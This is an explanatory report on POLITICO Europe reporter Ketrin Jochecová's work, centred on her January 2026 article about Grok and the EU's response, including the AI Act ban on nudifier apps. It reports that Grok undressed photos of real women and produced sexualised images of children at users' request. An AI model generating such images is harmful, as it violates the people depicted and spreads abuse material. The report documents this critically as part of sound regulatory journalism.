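# Ketrin Jochecová's POLITICO Europe reporting on AI and EU digital policy

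## Who Ketrin Jochecová is and what she covers

Ketrin Jochecová is a journalist at POLITICO Europe, a Brussels news organisation that covers European politics and policy. In November 2025, she described herself on Bluesky as a "breaking news reporter" (Jochecová, 2025), a role that involves covering events on any subject as they happen rather than following one policy field. Most of the work she shares there is about Czech and Slovak politics. Her byline also appears on at least one article about artificial intelligence, *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), which covers images that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

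One article is weak evidence that she is a technology reporter, and her Bluesky profile adds no more. In November 2025 it displayed twenty items, dated November 2024 to October 2025, and none of them deals with AI, online platforms or EU technology law. The profile's description of her job is also only reliable as of that date. Reporters change desks fairly often, so she may have moved since.

POLITICO started in the United States in 2007 and launched its European edition in April 2015. The European edition is based mainly in Brussels, with offices in London, Berlin and Paris. Axel Springer, a family-owned media company with headquarters in Berlin and New York, owns the whole group. The European newsroom writes for general readers on its website and for policy professionals who subscribe to POLITICO Pro, a more detailed paid service.

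Much of the news in Brussels starts at the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Reporters who cover technology there spend a lot of time on two of those laws. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must deal with illegal content and other risks. A specialist follows such laws for years, through drafts, guidance, deadlines and fines, but the stories Jochecová shares come from a different kind of job.

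### Her Czech and Slovak stories

Of the twenty items on her page, six are her own posts about POLITICO articles and fourteen are reposts of other accounts. Only the six are evidence of what she has reported herself. Her byline appears on the article about Slovak guesthouses. In two posts she claims the work in the first person, and in another she names her co-author. The other two, about the Czech president and about a plot to kill a dog, promote POLITICO articles in her own words without saying who wrote them. She probably did, but these posts are weaker evidence of that than a byline would be.

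Three of the six are about Andrej Babiš, the billionaire who leads the Czech party ANO and was prime minister from 2017 to 2021. All three date from the weeks before the parliamentary election of 3–4 October 2025.

The first scandal, in August, involved an ANO member of parliament who had allegedly tried to hire a hitman to kill a dog belonging to her ex-husband's new girlfriend. It became a national political issue partly because Czechs are so fond of dogs and partly because of how Babiš handled it. Jochecová called him "the Houdini of Czech politics" and wrote that he had turned the scandal into publicity for himself.

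An article a month later covered President Petr Pavel's constitutional option to refuse to appoint Babiš as prime minister, even if he won the election. Babiš was the clear favourite, but according to the article's summary, Pavel was considering refusing because of Babiš's business interests and ambivalence toward NATO.

Much of this proved correct. ANO won 34.5 per cent of the vote, against 23.3 per cent for Prime Minister Petr Fiala's governing coalition, according to Visegrad Insight's *What Babiš means for the EU*. Unable to govern alone, Babiš opened talks with two smaller parties, the Motorists and the far-right SPD. Pavel did eventually name him, and the new government took office on 15 December with the support of 108 of the 200 members of the lower house, according to *Babiš’s new government* (2025) by the Warsaw research institute OSW. But Babiš first had to address Pavel's objections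 to his ownership links to Agrofert, an agrochemical conglomerate. bne IntelliNews' *Liberals alarmed as new Czech cabinet headed by Andrej Babis signed in* reports that he resolved the matter by announcing, earlier in December, that he would dispose of the company. Anti-corruption groups warned that he could still act in its favour. Pavel never used his veto, but the obstacle described in the September article was real.

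For the last of the three, which she posted on 2 October, the day before voting began, Jochecová travelled to Ostrava, a city once famous for its steel, to understand why Babiš was the region's most popular politician. POLITICO's headline compared the area to the American rust belt, the old industrial states where many voters have moved toward populist candidates, and the summary attributed his comeback to voter discontent. The article is a feature based on her trip and interviews rather than a quick breaking news story.

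Her signed story on the guesthouses comes closest to EU policy, though it concerns farm policy. E&E News, an American energy and environment site that POLITICO owns, ran it on 12 September 2025. In *Not another farm fraud*, Jochecová (2025) reported allegations that Slovak officials had used European funds to build guesthouses that only insiders could stay in. The money was officially for rural tourism, but she wrote that some of the buildings had served as luxury villas for officials and their friends, and that some people lived in them permanently. Slovaks call it the Hacienda case. Michal Šimečka, who leads the opposition party Progressive Slovakia, alleged that Prime Minister Robert Fico's government and "his oligarchs" had misused tens of millions of euros. A former official quoted in the article called the Slovak farm payments agency a "bank for oligarchs".

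The agency distributes subsidies under the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of support for farmers. Millet News' *Slovakia faces EU funds misuse scandal echoing Greece’s OPEKEPE case* gave more detail from POLITICO's reporting, describing villas worth hundreds of thousands of euros, some of which could not be booked online, and officials who allegedly used EU money to build homes for relatives. The comparison with Greece, which Jochecová also made in her opening lines, refers to a scandal over the Greek agency that does the same job.

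Zuzana Šubová, a former anti-corruption chief, argued that the agency's audits and controls had failed for years and that the whole system was at fault. She hoped to get the European Commission and the European Parliament to re-examine how the money is paid out. European Newsroom reported that the agriculture minister instead blamed individuals and pointed to a further inspection by his ministry. The dispute was still going in January 2026. In *Ministry*, a dispatch from the Slovak news agency TASR, the ministry responded to an opposition MP's accusations about one guesthouse. It said that nobody linked to the guesthouse had faced charges when the agency paid out, and that the agency had checked that the owner met the conditions. This reply addresses whether the payment was legal, but not whether tourists ever stayed there.

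The article that Jochecová shared in February 2025, on the quarrel between Czechia and Slovakia, also focuses on Fico. She wrote that political relations between them had "rarely been worse", even counting 1993, when Czechoslovakia split peacefully into two states. In its summary, POLITICO attributed the bitterness to Fico's turn away from the West and toward Moscow.

Other outlets also reported poor relations, so Jochecová's judgement that they had "rarely been worse" was not unusual. *Czech-Slovak relations chill to glacial* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, reported in June that ties between the two countries had been extremely close until recently and had suffered above all over Ukraine. Radio Prague International's *Czech-Slovak relations souring as prime ministers Fiala and Fico meet in Brussels* described an exchange before that meeting. Fico accused Czech politicians and media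 of meddling in Slovak affairs, and Fiala replied that he found it strange to hear more criticism of Brussels than of Moscow from Bratislava.

The oldest of the six posts, from November 2024, is the least tied to daily news. Jochecová and her colleague Sarah Wheaton wrote about Elena Gorolová, a Roma woman whom doctors in communist Czechoslovakia forcibly sterilised under a government-sponsored eugenics programme. Gorolová kept telling her story in public until the Czech government listened. The headline is about several women and whether compensation is enough to end their fight.

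The fourteen reposts range much more widely. They cover Belgium's new cabinet (four of its fifteen ministers are women), damage to an undersea power cable in the Baltic, Donald Trump's interest in Greenland, elections in Croatia and Georgia, the end of a defence pact between Chad and France, and the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Four are about Slovakia. This list should not be read as her portfolio, because a repost shows only that she thought an article worth sharing. She may have worked on one or two of the articles, but the posts do not include bylines.

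The six are also a biased sample, because reporters tend to promote the pieces they are proudest of, usually the long ones, and seldom post about quick news items. Her page is therefore a poor measure of how often she has written about any subject, including technology. It is better evidence of her interests and contacts, which are plainly Czech and Slovak.

### Breaking news and the technology beat

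A beat is a subject that a newsroom assigns to one reporter or team long term. POLITICO's job advertisements show fairly concretely how a beat differs from breaking news.

In about 2024, Roush's *Politico seeks a tech reporter in Europe*, on the trade site Talking Biz News, described a vacancy at POLITICO Europe for a technology reporter in Brussels, whose beat could include AI. POLITICO Europe wanted someone who understood how policy is made and could develop sources in governments, industry organisations and interest groups. The reporter would write for POLITICO Pro's subscribers and general readers, take regular turns running a daily policy newsletter, and speak at events. Knowledge of the field was only "a plus", and reporters build expertise mostly by staying on a beat, talking to the same officials every week and noticing changes in the wording of drafts.

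A breaking news reporter has no such fixed subject. POLITICO's *Breaking News Reporter*, a job advertisement online in May 2026, asked for people eager to "switch coverage areas on the fly". The successful candidate might quickly write up a press conference one day and lead the main story on the homepage the next, with urgent news alerts in between. POLITICO also expected such reporters to pitch "enterprise" stories, which begin with a reporter's own idea rather than an event. Jochecová's trip to Ostrava would fit that description well. The advertised post was in the United States, however, and the Brussels desk may divide its work differently.

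Evidence from Brussels supports this. In 2024 POLITICO's editors promoted Alistair Walker, who managed breaking news there, to run a new company-wide breaking news operation. In *POLITICO names Alistair Walker editor, Global Breaking News*, Anderlini, Harris and colleagues praised him for leading fast coverage of subjects ranging from Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats to the politics of the Olympic Games. They wrote that the European newsroom had editors on duty around the clock, some of them in Australia, but could not assign stories to reporters in North America. The American newsroom had far more reporters, but its website had few or no staff for hours overnight. The new team was to draw on people in every time zone. Who writes a story on such a desk probably depends a good deal on who is working when it breaks.

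POLITICO told applicants for the technology job, too, that "breaking news is the primary goal", which can be confusing because the term has two senses. For a beat reporter, it means getting information before anyone else does, such as a leaked draft or a decision that officials have yet to announce. A breaking news desk mostly covers events that are already public, and the skill is in writing them up quickly and correctly.

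POLITICO has a separate technology team, the kind suited to continuous coverage of the AI Act. In February 2026, POLITICO advertised for a Technology and AI Editor in Brussels to manage a group of policy journalists and editors, edit a daily newsletter for subscribers and direct coverage of how the EU regulates AI and governs large platforms. The company's new global editor-in-chief had made the field a strategic priority.

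Technology stories still reach the breaking news desk because some of them become general political news. EU rules for American technology companies are now part of a wider quarrel between Brussels and Washington. DW noted that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has tied lower tariffs to weaker EU technology regulation. A dispute over a chatbot can become a story about trade or diplomacy within a day. Jochecová's article on Grok began similarly, with an interview in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, attacked Musk's platform X. A good general reporter can write that up from the interview, the company's response and some recent background, without having followed the DSA for years. POLITICO does not publish how its editors assign stories, so this explanation of why she got the story is an inference, but it is a fairly ordinary way for a breaking news reporter to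 end up writing about AI.

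## Her January 2026 report on Grok and sexualised deepfakes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request. AFP's *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) gives two typical prompts, "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". The resulting deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered images that seem to show a real person, spread on X itself. POLITICO published Jochecová's article about them on 12 January 2026, headlined "'Unthinkable behavior': Von der Leyen slams Musk's AI for undressing photos of women". The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects reports on how companies treat people, republished an extract under a plainer title about the Commission president criticising X.

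The article is only about 300 words long. Nearly everything in it was already public, so other reports can confirm most of it.

### What the article reported

The report opens with Ursula von der Leyen, who said she was "appalled" that a technology platform let users "digitally undress women and children online" and warned, "If they don't act, we will." Jochecová took these words from an interview with several European media outlets. The article's full text, which a blogger copied under the title *Musk’s AI is undressing photos of women*, lists Reuters and the Italian daily Corriere della Sera among them. The quotations are reliable, since Agence Europe's *If X doesn't act, we will* reported the same interview on the same day. Its English differs slightly, probably because of translation. Nothing in Jochecová's article indicates that von der Leyen spoke to POLITICO, and Jochecová was probably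 writing up other journalists' interview.

She gave the least support for her next claim, that since the beginning of January thousands of women and teenagers, some of them public figures, had reported that Grok had "undressed" their photos and put them in bikinis. This is her own summary, and she gave no source for the number. Other published figures count images instead. According to Eunews, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, an NGO, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 artificial images of child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. Thousands of complaints would be plausible on that scale, but an image count cannot confirm how many people complained.

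The mention of bikinis also makes the affair sound milder than it was. Vergnolle describes images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. Jochecová herself writes of women and teenagers, and her article mentions children only when quoting von der Leyen.

She then wrote that the tool had prompted investigations by regulators in Brussels, Dublin, Paris and London. This was slightly imprecise about Brussels, since the Commission had not yet opened a formal case about Grok. Rolland-Calligaro (2026) reported in *Grok's AI porn must stop* on 8 January that the Commission was "looking into the matter" and that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from the liberal group Renew Europe had written to von der Leyen to demand immediate action. In her next sentence, Jochecová more precisely tied the Commission's latest step to an existing investigation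 of how X moderates content.

On Thursday 8 January the Commission officially ordered X to keep "all internal documents and data relating to Grok". Such an order preserves evidence and does not find that a company has broken the law. Jochecová added that the Commission had called the images "illegal", "appalling" and "disgusting". The speaker was its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 5 January, "This is not spicy. This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors* has "revolting" where Fortune has "appalling", again probably because of translation. Journalists routinely attribute a spokesperson's words to the institution, but here that slightly blurs the difference between a spokesperson calling an image illegal and a legal ruling.

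X then limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The Saudi newspaper Okaz also reported the change, dated it to the Friday, and linked it to complaints about the feature. Jochecová wrote that X acted "in response" directly after describing the Commission's order, so a reader could easily conclude that the order alone caused the change. The timing fits, but X was by then under pressure from several sources. Regnier replied that the new limit did not end the EU's investigation. Jochecová paraphrased him and did not give his reasons, but a fairly obvious one is that a paywall reduces the number of people who can use a tool without changing what it will make.

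In the last part of the article, on relations with the United States, Jochecová wrote that Brussels had fined X €120 million a month earlier for breaching the DSA. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, dates the fine to 5 December 2025 and lists three breaches, starting with the blue checkmark, which the Commission considered a misleading sign that an account was certified. Simpere (2026), in *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe’s digital rules*, mentions the checkmark and a lack of transparency. The fine was not about AI images, but Jochecová did not explain what the breaches were, and a reader new to the subject might well have assumed that they had something to do with deepfakes.

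Jochecová writes that the fine "sparked" a forceful American reaction, including a travel ban on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who was the DSA's chief architect. Simpere also treats the measures as retaliation and adds that they applied to four members of NGOs as well. Jochecová mentions neither those four nor Washington's explanation for the ban.

### Whom she quoted and what she left out

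The article quotes only the Commission's president and its spokesperson. POLITICO asked X to comment on von der Leyen's criticism, but the final line reports that the company "did not immediately respond". The article quotes no victims, MEPs, lawyers or American officials. That is normal for a short news item written on the day of an interview, but it meant readers got largely the Commission's account of the dispute.

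She also left out earlier problems with Grok. Regnier had told reporters that this was not the first time Grok had generated such output. Fortune reported that the Commission had asked X for information after Grok spread Holocaust denial in 2025, and was still analysing X's answer when the new scandal broke.

The article's most important omission is the AI Act. It covers the DSA and Musk, but the EU was already revising the AI Act, and some MEPs wanted to use new law against this kind of software. In Rolland-Calligaro's piece, published four days before Jochecová's, the MEP Veronika Cifrová said, "Nudifiers and AI-generated child pornography should be banned in Europe." A technology reporter would probably have raised that possibility, but a general reporter with 300 words and a new quotation from the Commission's president had less reason to.

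Jochecová stated no opinion of her own. "Appalled" and "unthinkable" are von der Leyen's words. Jochecová came closest to comment in a sentence of the full text, omitted from the Centre's extract, where she called the scandal "a fresh test of the EU's resolve" to rein in Musk and other American technology companies. She was interpreting events, as is very common in Brussels news, but did not recommend what the EU should do. She used the idea of a test only to introduce the fine, whereas Vergnolle used it eleven months later to begin an argument for tougher enforcement. The verbs "blasted" in the first line and "slams" in the headline are stronger than the analysis, though editors often write headlines.

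Searches for her name turn up no other signed article on AI, online platforms or American pressure on the EU's digital rules. Such searches easily miss short news items, so she may have written others.

### The two investigations of X

By the "ongoing investigation", Jochecová meant proceedings that the Commission had opened on 18 December 2023. LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) says they concerned the spread of illegal content and information manipulation. The proceedings had already led to the December fine but were still open.

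The European Commission opened its formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after her article. Its legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). These require X to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its services, meaning harms that can come from how the whole platform works, not just from individual posts. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), investigators are examining whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok's functions into the platform in the EU, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to people's physical and mental well-being. They are also examining whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions that would seriously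 change those risks.

So the case is mainly about X's preparation. The Commission does not have to review each image, and X could in principle lose even if it had deleted every reported image.

On the same day, the Commission widened the 2023 proceedings to cover X's recommender systems, the software that selects which posts each user sees. According to PPC Land, this includes X's switch to recommendations based on Grok. The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve Grok, the new one as an image generator and the old one as part of the system that ranks posts.

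Von der Leyen's statement at the launch closely followed her interview. She said the EU would not hand over consent and child protection to technology companies "to violate and monetise". Her warning had led to a formal case within a fortnight. But the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that her own office had delayed the start of the case, as DW noted in an article about Brussels' caution toward American companies. If Handelsblatt is right, von der Leyen was bolder in public than her office was in private. But this is one newspaper's account, and any delay could have had ordinary legal reasons as well as diplomatic ones.

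By early December 2026 the Grok investigation had still not produced a decision. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported on 15 July that the EU had accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches behind the earlier fine, but that agreement did not settle anything about Grok.

Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, makes a fairly strong case against X. X had published three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

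Much depends on whether X had to include Grok in those reports. X could argue that at least some of Grok's three variants are separate from the social network. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She wants the Commission to establish that platforms cannot leave out integrated services whenever they like. She also fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA against child abuse material, the most clearly illegal type of content, it will have a harder time with disinformation or addictive design.

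### The ban on nudifier apps

The EU also responded with new legislation. Nudifier apps turn ordinary photos of real people into nude or sexualised ones, and the AI Act did not originally ban them by name. The Commission had proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, before the scandal reached its height. Eunews reports that the European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek a ban, and that the responsible committees backed their version of the amendments on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament approved the final agreement in June. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the negotiations, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban".

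The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the ban law and delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Jarovsky (2026) quotes the new wording of Article 5 in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use AI that creates or alters realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if there is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from that person. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to do so, such as for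 police work.

A company that supplies an AI system can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. The second, which applies to general tools such as Grok, is to offer a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The regulation's introductory text gives examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting its use. The supplier's safeguards must prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. X's decision in January to charge for image generation would probably not have been enough by itself.

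Deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally, break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Generating such an image by accident does not breach it.

The ban is narrower than the publicity suggests. The introductory text excludes realistic images of partly naked people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. The ban would therefore not cover many of the images Jochecová described, in which Grok put women in bikinis. It would still cover some, because the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, and other laws may cover the rest.

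Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized firms. For much of the year, it was unclear who would impose them. In June a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully defined how work would be divided between national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short a time to judge enforcement, but the sites' operators had known the date since July.

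## Who signed POLITICO's reporting on the AI Act

No article about the AI Act has turned up with Jochecová's byline, alone or shared. Pieter Haeck, who has also written for the Belgian business newspapers De Tijd and L'Echo, wrote or co-wrote every POLITICO story on the Act that has been found with a named byline. Most of these stories date from spring 2026. It is much less clear who covered the law for POLITICO in 2023 and 2024.

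Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* is the most convenient free index to this coverage. Uuk writes it every two weeks with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. He often names both the reporter and the outlet when he summarises a story, but his credits are slightly weaker evidence than a printed byline because he could leave out a co-author.

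The index also has large gaps. Uuk picks a few stories for each issue, and his institute lobbies on AI policy, so his choices probably lean toward its concerns. Issues 77, 99 and 103 credit no stories to POLITICO, while issue 101 credits three. Jochecová's name doesn't appear in these four issues or in the lead items of issues 52 to 66, which cover May to December 2024. This is only a partial check, since the newsletter passed its hundredth issue in spring 2026. Much of POLITICO's policy reporting is also behind the paywall of POLITICO Pro, where business subscriptions cost from high four figures to high six figures, according to the encyclopedia site EncycloReader.

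These gaps matter more for Jochecová than for a specialist. A breaking news reporter's story on the Act would most likely be a short item on a vote or a press conference, which Uuk would have little reason to include. Her absence from his newsletter does not prove that she never covered the law.

### The deal and the final votes

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its main terms on 8 December 2023, after a last round of talks that took 37 hours. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Thierry Breton (2023), whom the US government later banned from travelling to the United States, called the result "Historic!" and promised that the law would help European start-ups as well as regulate them.

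In the weeks after the deal, France and Germany, among others, argued for looser requirements in some areas, including for the most powerful AI. The member states' ambassadors still approved the deal on 2 February 2024, and a source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little at the last minute (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). Parliament passed the law on 13 March (GZERO Media's *How to govern the unknown*), and the Council, which represents the national governments, approved it on 21 May.

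The Act sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Spam filters face no obligations, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure, must meet detailed requirements. A separate chapter covers the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Much of the later dispute was over that chapter and the high-risk rules.

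The bylines on POLITICO's stories about the December deal and the 2024 votes are unconfirmed. In the lead items of his 2024 issues, Uuk mostly credits reporters at other outlets: Jacob Wulff Wold, Eliza Gkritsi and Théophane Hartmann at Euractiv, Cynthia Kroet at Euronews, and Luca Bertuzzi at MLex, a news service on regulation. He credits several of them repeatedly, and cites POLITICO once, without naming a reporter.

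### The code of practice

According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, that one item appeared in POLITICO's policy newsletter Morning Tech in July 2024. It was about a letter from seven MEPs to the AI Office on the planned code of practice for general-purpose models. The Act sets out model makers' duties in fairly general terms, and the voluntary code explains how to fulfil them. The MEPs had heard that the Commission meant to start by involving only the companies that make the models. They feared that these companies would define their own obligations, and asked the AI Office to include civil society. The item was behind the paywall, and its author is unknown.

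Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part in the drafting, which opened with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, in which model makers and other participants already disagreed over how much data the companies should disclose and how they should assess risks. Thirteen experts led the work through several drafts. They missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 after the Commission extended consultations at participants' request.

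By then some of the Act's negotiators were unhappy. Seven MEPs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, about the third draft of the code. They objected that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that sign accept its commitments. The MEPs' point was that even signatories could now skip these ones.

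The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. It has three parts, on transparency, copyright and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a note for MEPs, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) called the code key to implementing the Act and described the discussions around it as "heated". No named POLITICO author has been identified for coverage of the later drafts or the publication.

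### Lobbying and pressure from Washington

Some of the pressure came from American companies. In spring 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation that accused large technology firms of weakening the code. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the groups found that nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model makers were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had less access and learned little about what happened in those workshops.

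Google had complained of the opposite problem, that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the developers were a small minority in the general meetings but also had their own workshops. The Commission maintained that everyone had equal opportunities to take part. The attendance figures are good evidence of unequal access, but finding out which changes in the text came from lobbying would require comparing successive drafts with what the companies asked for.

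The American government also got involved. President Trump signed an executive order threatening tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter proposing that it streamline the draft code and delete certain provisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*. Meyer's *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* had already reported in March 2025 that lawmakers who helped shape the Act feared the EU would give way. An AI Office official told Euronews that American companies were still "very proactive" in the drafting and that their attitude had not changed with the new administration. The official's remarks offer some reassurance about the companies but little information about the pressure from Washington.

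POLITICO covered the effect of this lobbying in June 2025, but the story is available here only through Gülen's (2025) retelling for the technology site Dataconomy, *Why the EU’s landmark AI Act might not go as planned*. According to the retelling, the Act might be revised because of industry lobbying and a changed political climate, which worried safety advocates and left companies uncertain. Gülen attributes the reporting to POLITICO, but its author is unconfirmed. Haeck shared a 2025 byline with Eliza Gkritsi on a report that the Commission might adjust the Act to promote innovation. This could be the same story, but nothing firmly connects the two.

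### The delay

Calls for a pause increased that month. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson decided to raise the idea with other EU leaders in Brussels and became the first head of government to call for one (Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025)). On 1 July a group of European technology executives, founders and investors made the same demand and cited him (MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)). Their best argument was that the code was late and companies could hardly prepare for rules without the documents explaining them.

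MLex noted on 1 July that the Commission was open to delays if the tools for compliance were not ready in time. Yet Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to Uuk's issue of 8 July. The general-purpose rules applied on time in August. In November Fortune ran a headline about the EU considering a weaker Act under pressure from Trump and American technology companies, and later that month the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a delay to the high-risk rules.

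The Omnibus was part of a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists a companion proposal on data and cybersecurity, a data strategy and a plan for digital business wallets, with a broader review of existing digital law to follow. Amnesty International called the proposals an unprecedented rollback of digital protections and warned that a delay would let companies put some systems on the market early without meeting all the obligations. Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, questioned the economic case, arguing that the Act could hardly explain why Europe lagged behind in AI when many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. They pointed instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs and a shortage of computing power.

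Parliament still backed a delay, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. MEPs wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. They also added the ban on nudifier apps. Since the original high-risk deadline was August 2026, negotiators had only a few months to turn this into law.

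Haeck's best-documented story on the Act is from April 2026, when he reported for POLITICO that negotiators from Parliament and the member states had talked for hours and left without a deal or a date for another meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* credits him by name and summarises the article. The negotiators disagreed mainly over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, with German support, wanted makers of these products to follow their own industries' safety laws instead of the AI Act. Several member states and the centre-left objected.

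A manufacturer of industrial robots already has to satisfy EU machinery law, and meeting a second set of requirements for the AI inside the robot may take time and money without making it much safer. But one advantage of the AI Act is that it applies similar rules to similar risks in every industry. If each industry gets its own version, some protections could be lost. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Maximilian Henning reported for Euractiv that Merz's own coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had written to their MEPs the day before the talks, urging them to resist.

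On 6 May POLITICO published a follow-up by Haeck (2026), *Germany set to secure win for industry in AI talks*, about an exemption for machinery. Negotiators reached a deal that month. According to the Commission's announcement, as described in the EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), the agreement "clarified" how the Act fits with the EU's machinery law. "Clarified" is much milder than "win", though both words may well describe the same concession.

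The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028. Parliament had asked for both dates. The deal also extended some privileges of small businesses to slightly larger ones and gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

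### The AI Office begins its work

The AI Office spent its first two years mostly on preparation. In 2024 it recruited national experts and organised the drafting of the code. In 2025 it planned to spend about €9 million on outside contractors to help assess dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who helped draft the Act, expected enforcement to suffer from a lack of money and staff. He said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies.

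Outside oversight of the Office was also slow to begin. Thirty-five organisations and researchers complained in spring 2026 that the Advisory Forum, the only formal channel for civil society in the Act's implementation, still did not exist seven months after applications closed.

Haeck's other two credited stories come from the same weeks as the failed talks. Both are about Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had decided not to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the first, he reported that Parliament's internal market committee had invited Anthropic, Virkkunen, the AI Office's head Lucilla Sioli and the EU's cybersecurity agency to a hearing on the safety and cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. He wrote the second with Kathryn Carlson, the only co-author Uuk credits with him in that issue. They reported that Anthropic had briefed the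 Commission on the model's technical details and cyber risks, and Regnier confirmed the briefing.

The second story shows the code of practice being applied to a case that arose after it was drafted. Anthropic had signed the code, under which it is expected to assess and reduce cybersecurity risks, and was in regular contact with the AI Office. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain argued in Tech Policy Press that the Act gave the Office a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU. He noted that Britain had tested the model and published results within six days, but that its approach depended on the company's goodwill.

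The Office could not yet enforce these rules when Haeck and Carlson wrote. Its main powers date from 2 August 2026. According to an analysis by Joel Christoph in Lawfare, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Office can demand technical documents from a model's maker, commission an independent evaluation with access to the model, and require changes. In an extreme case, it can order the company to withdraw the model from the market. A company that fails to comply with a request for information or an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office has said that it will still try technical discussions with companies first and use its formal powers if the discussions fail.
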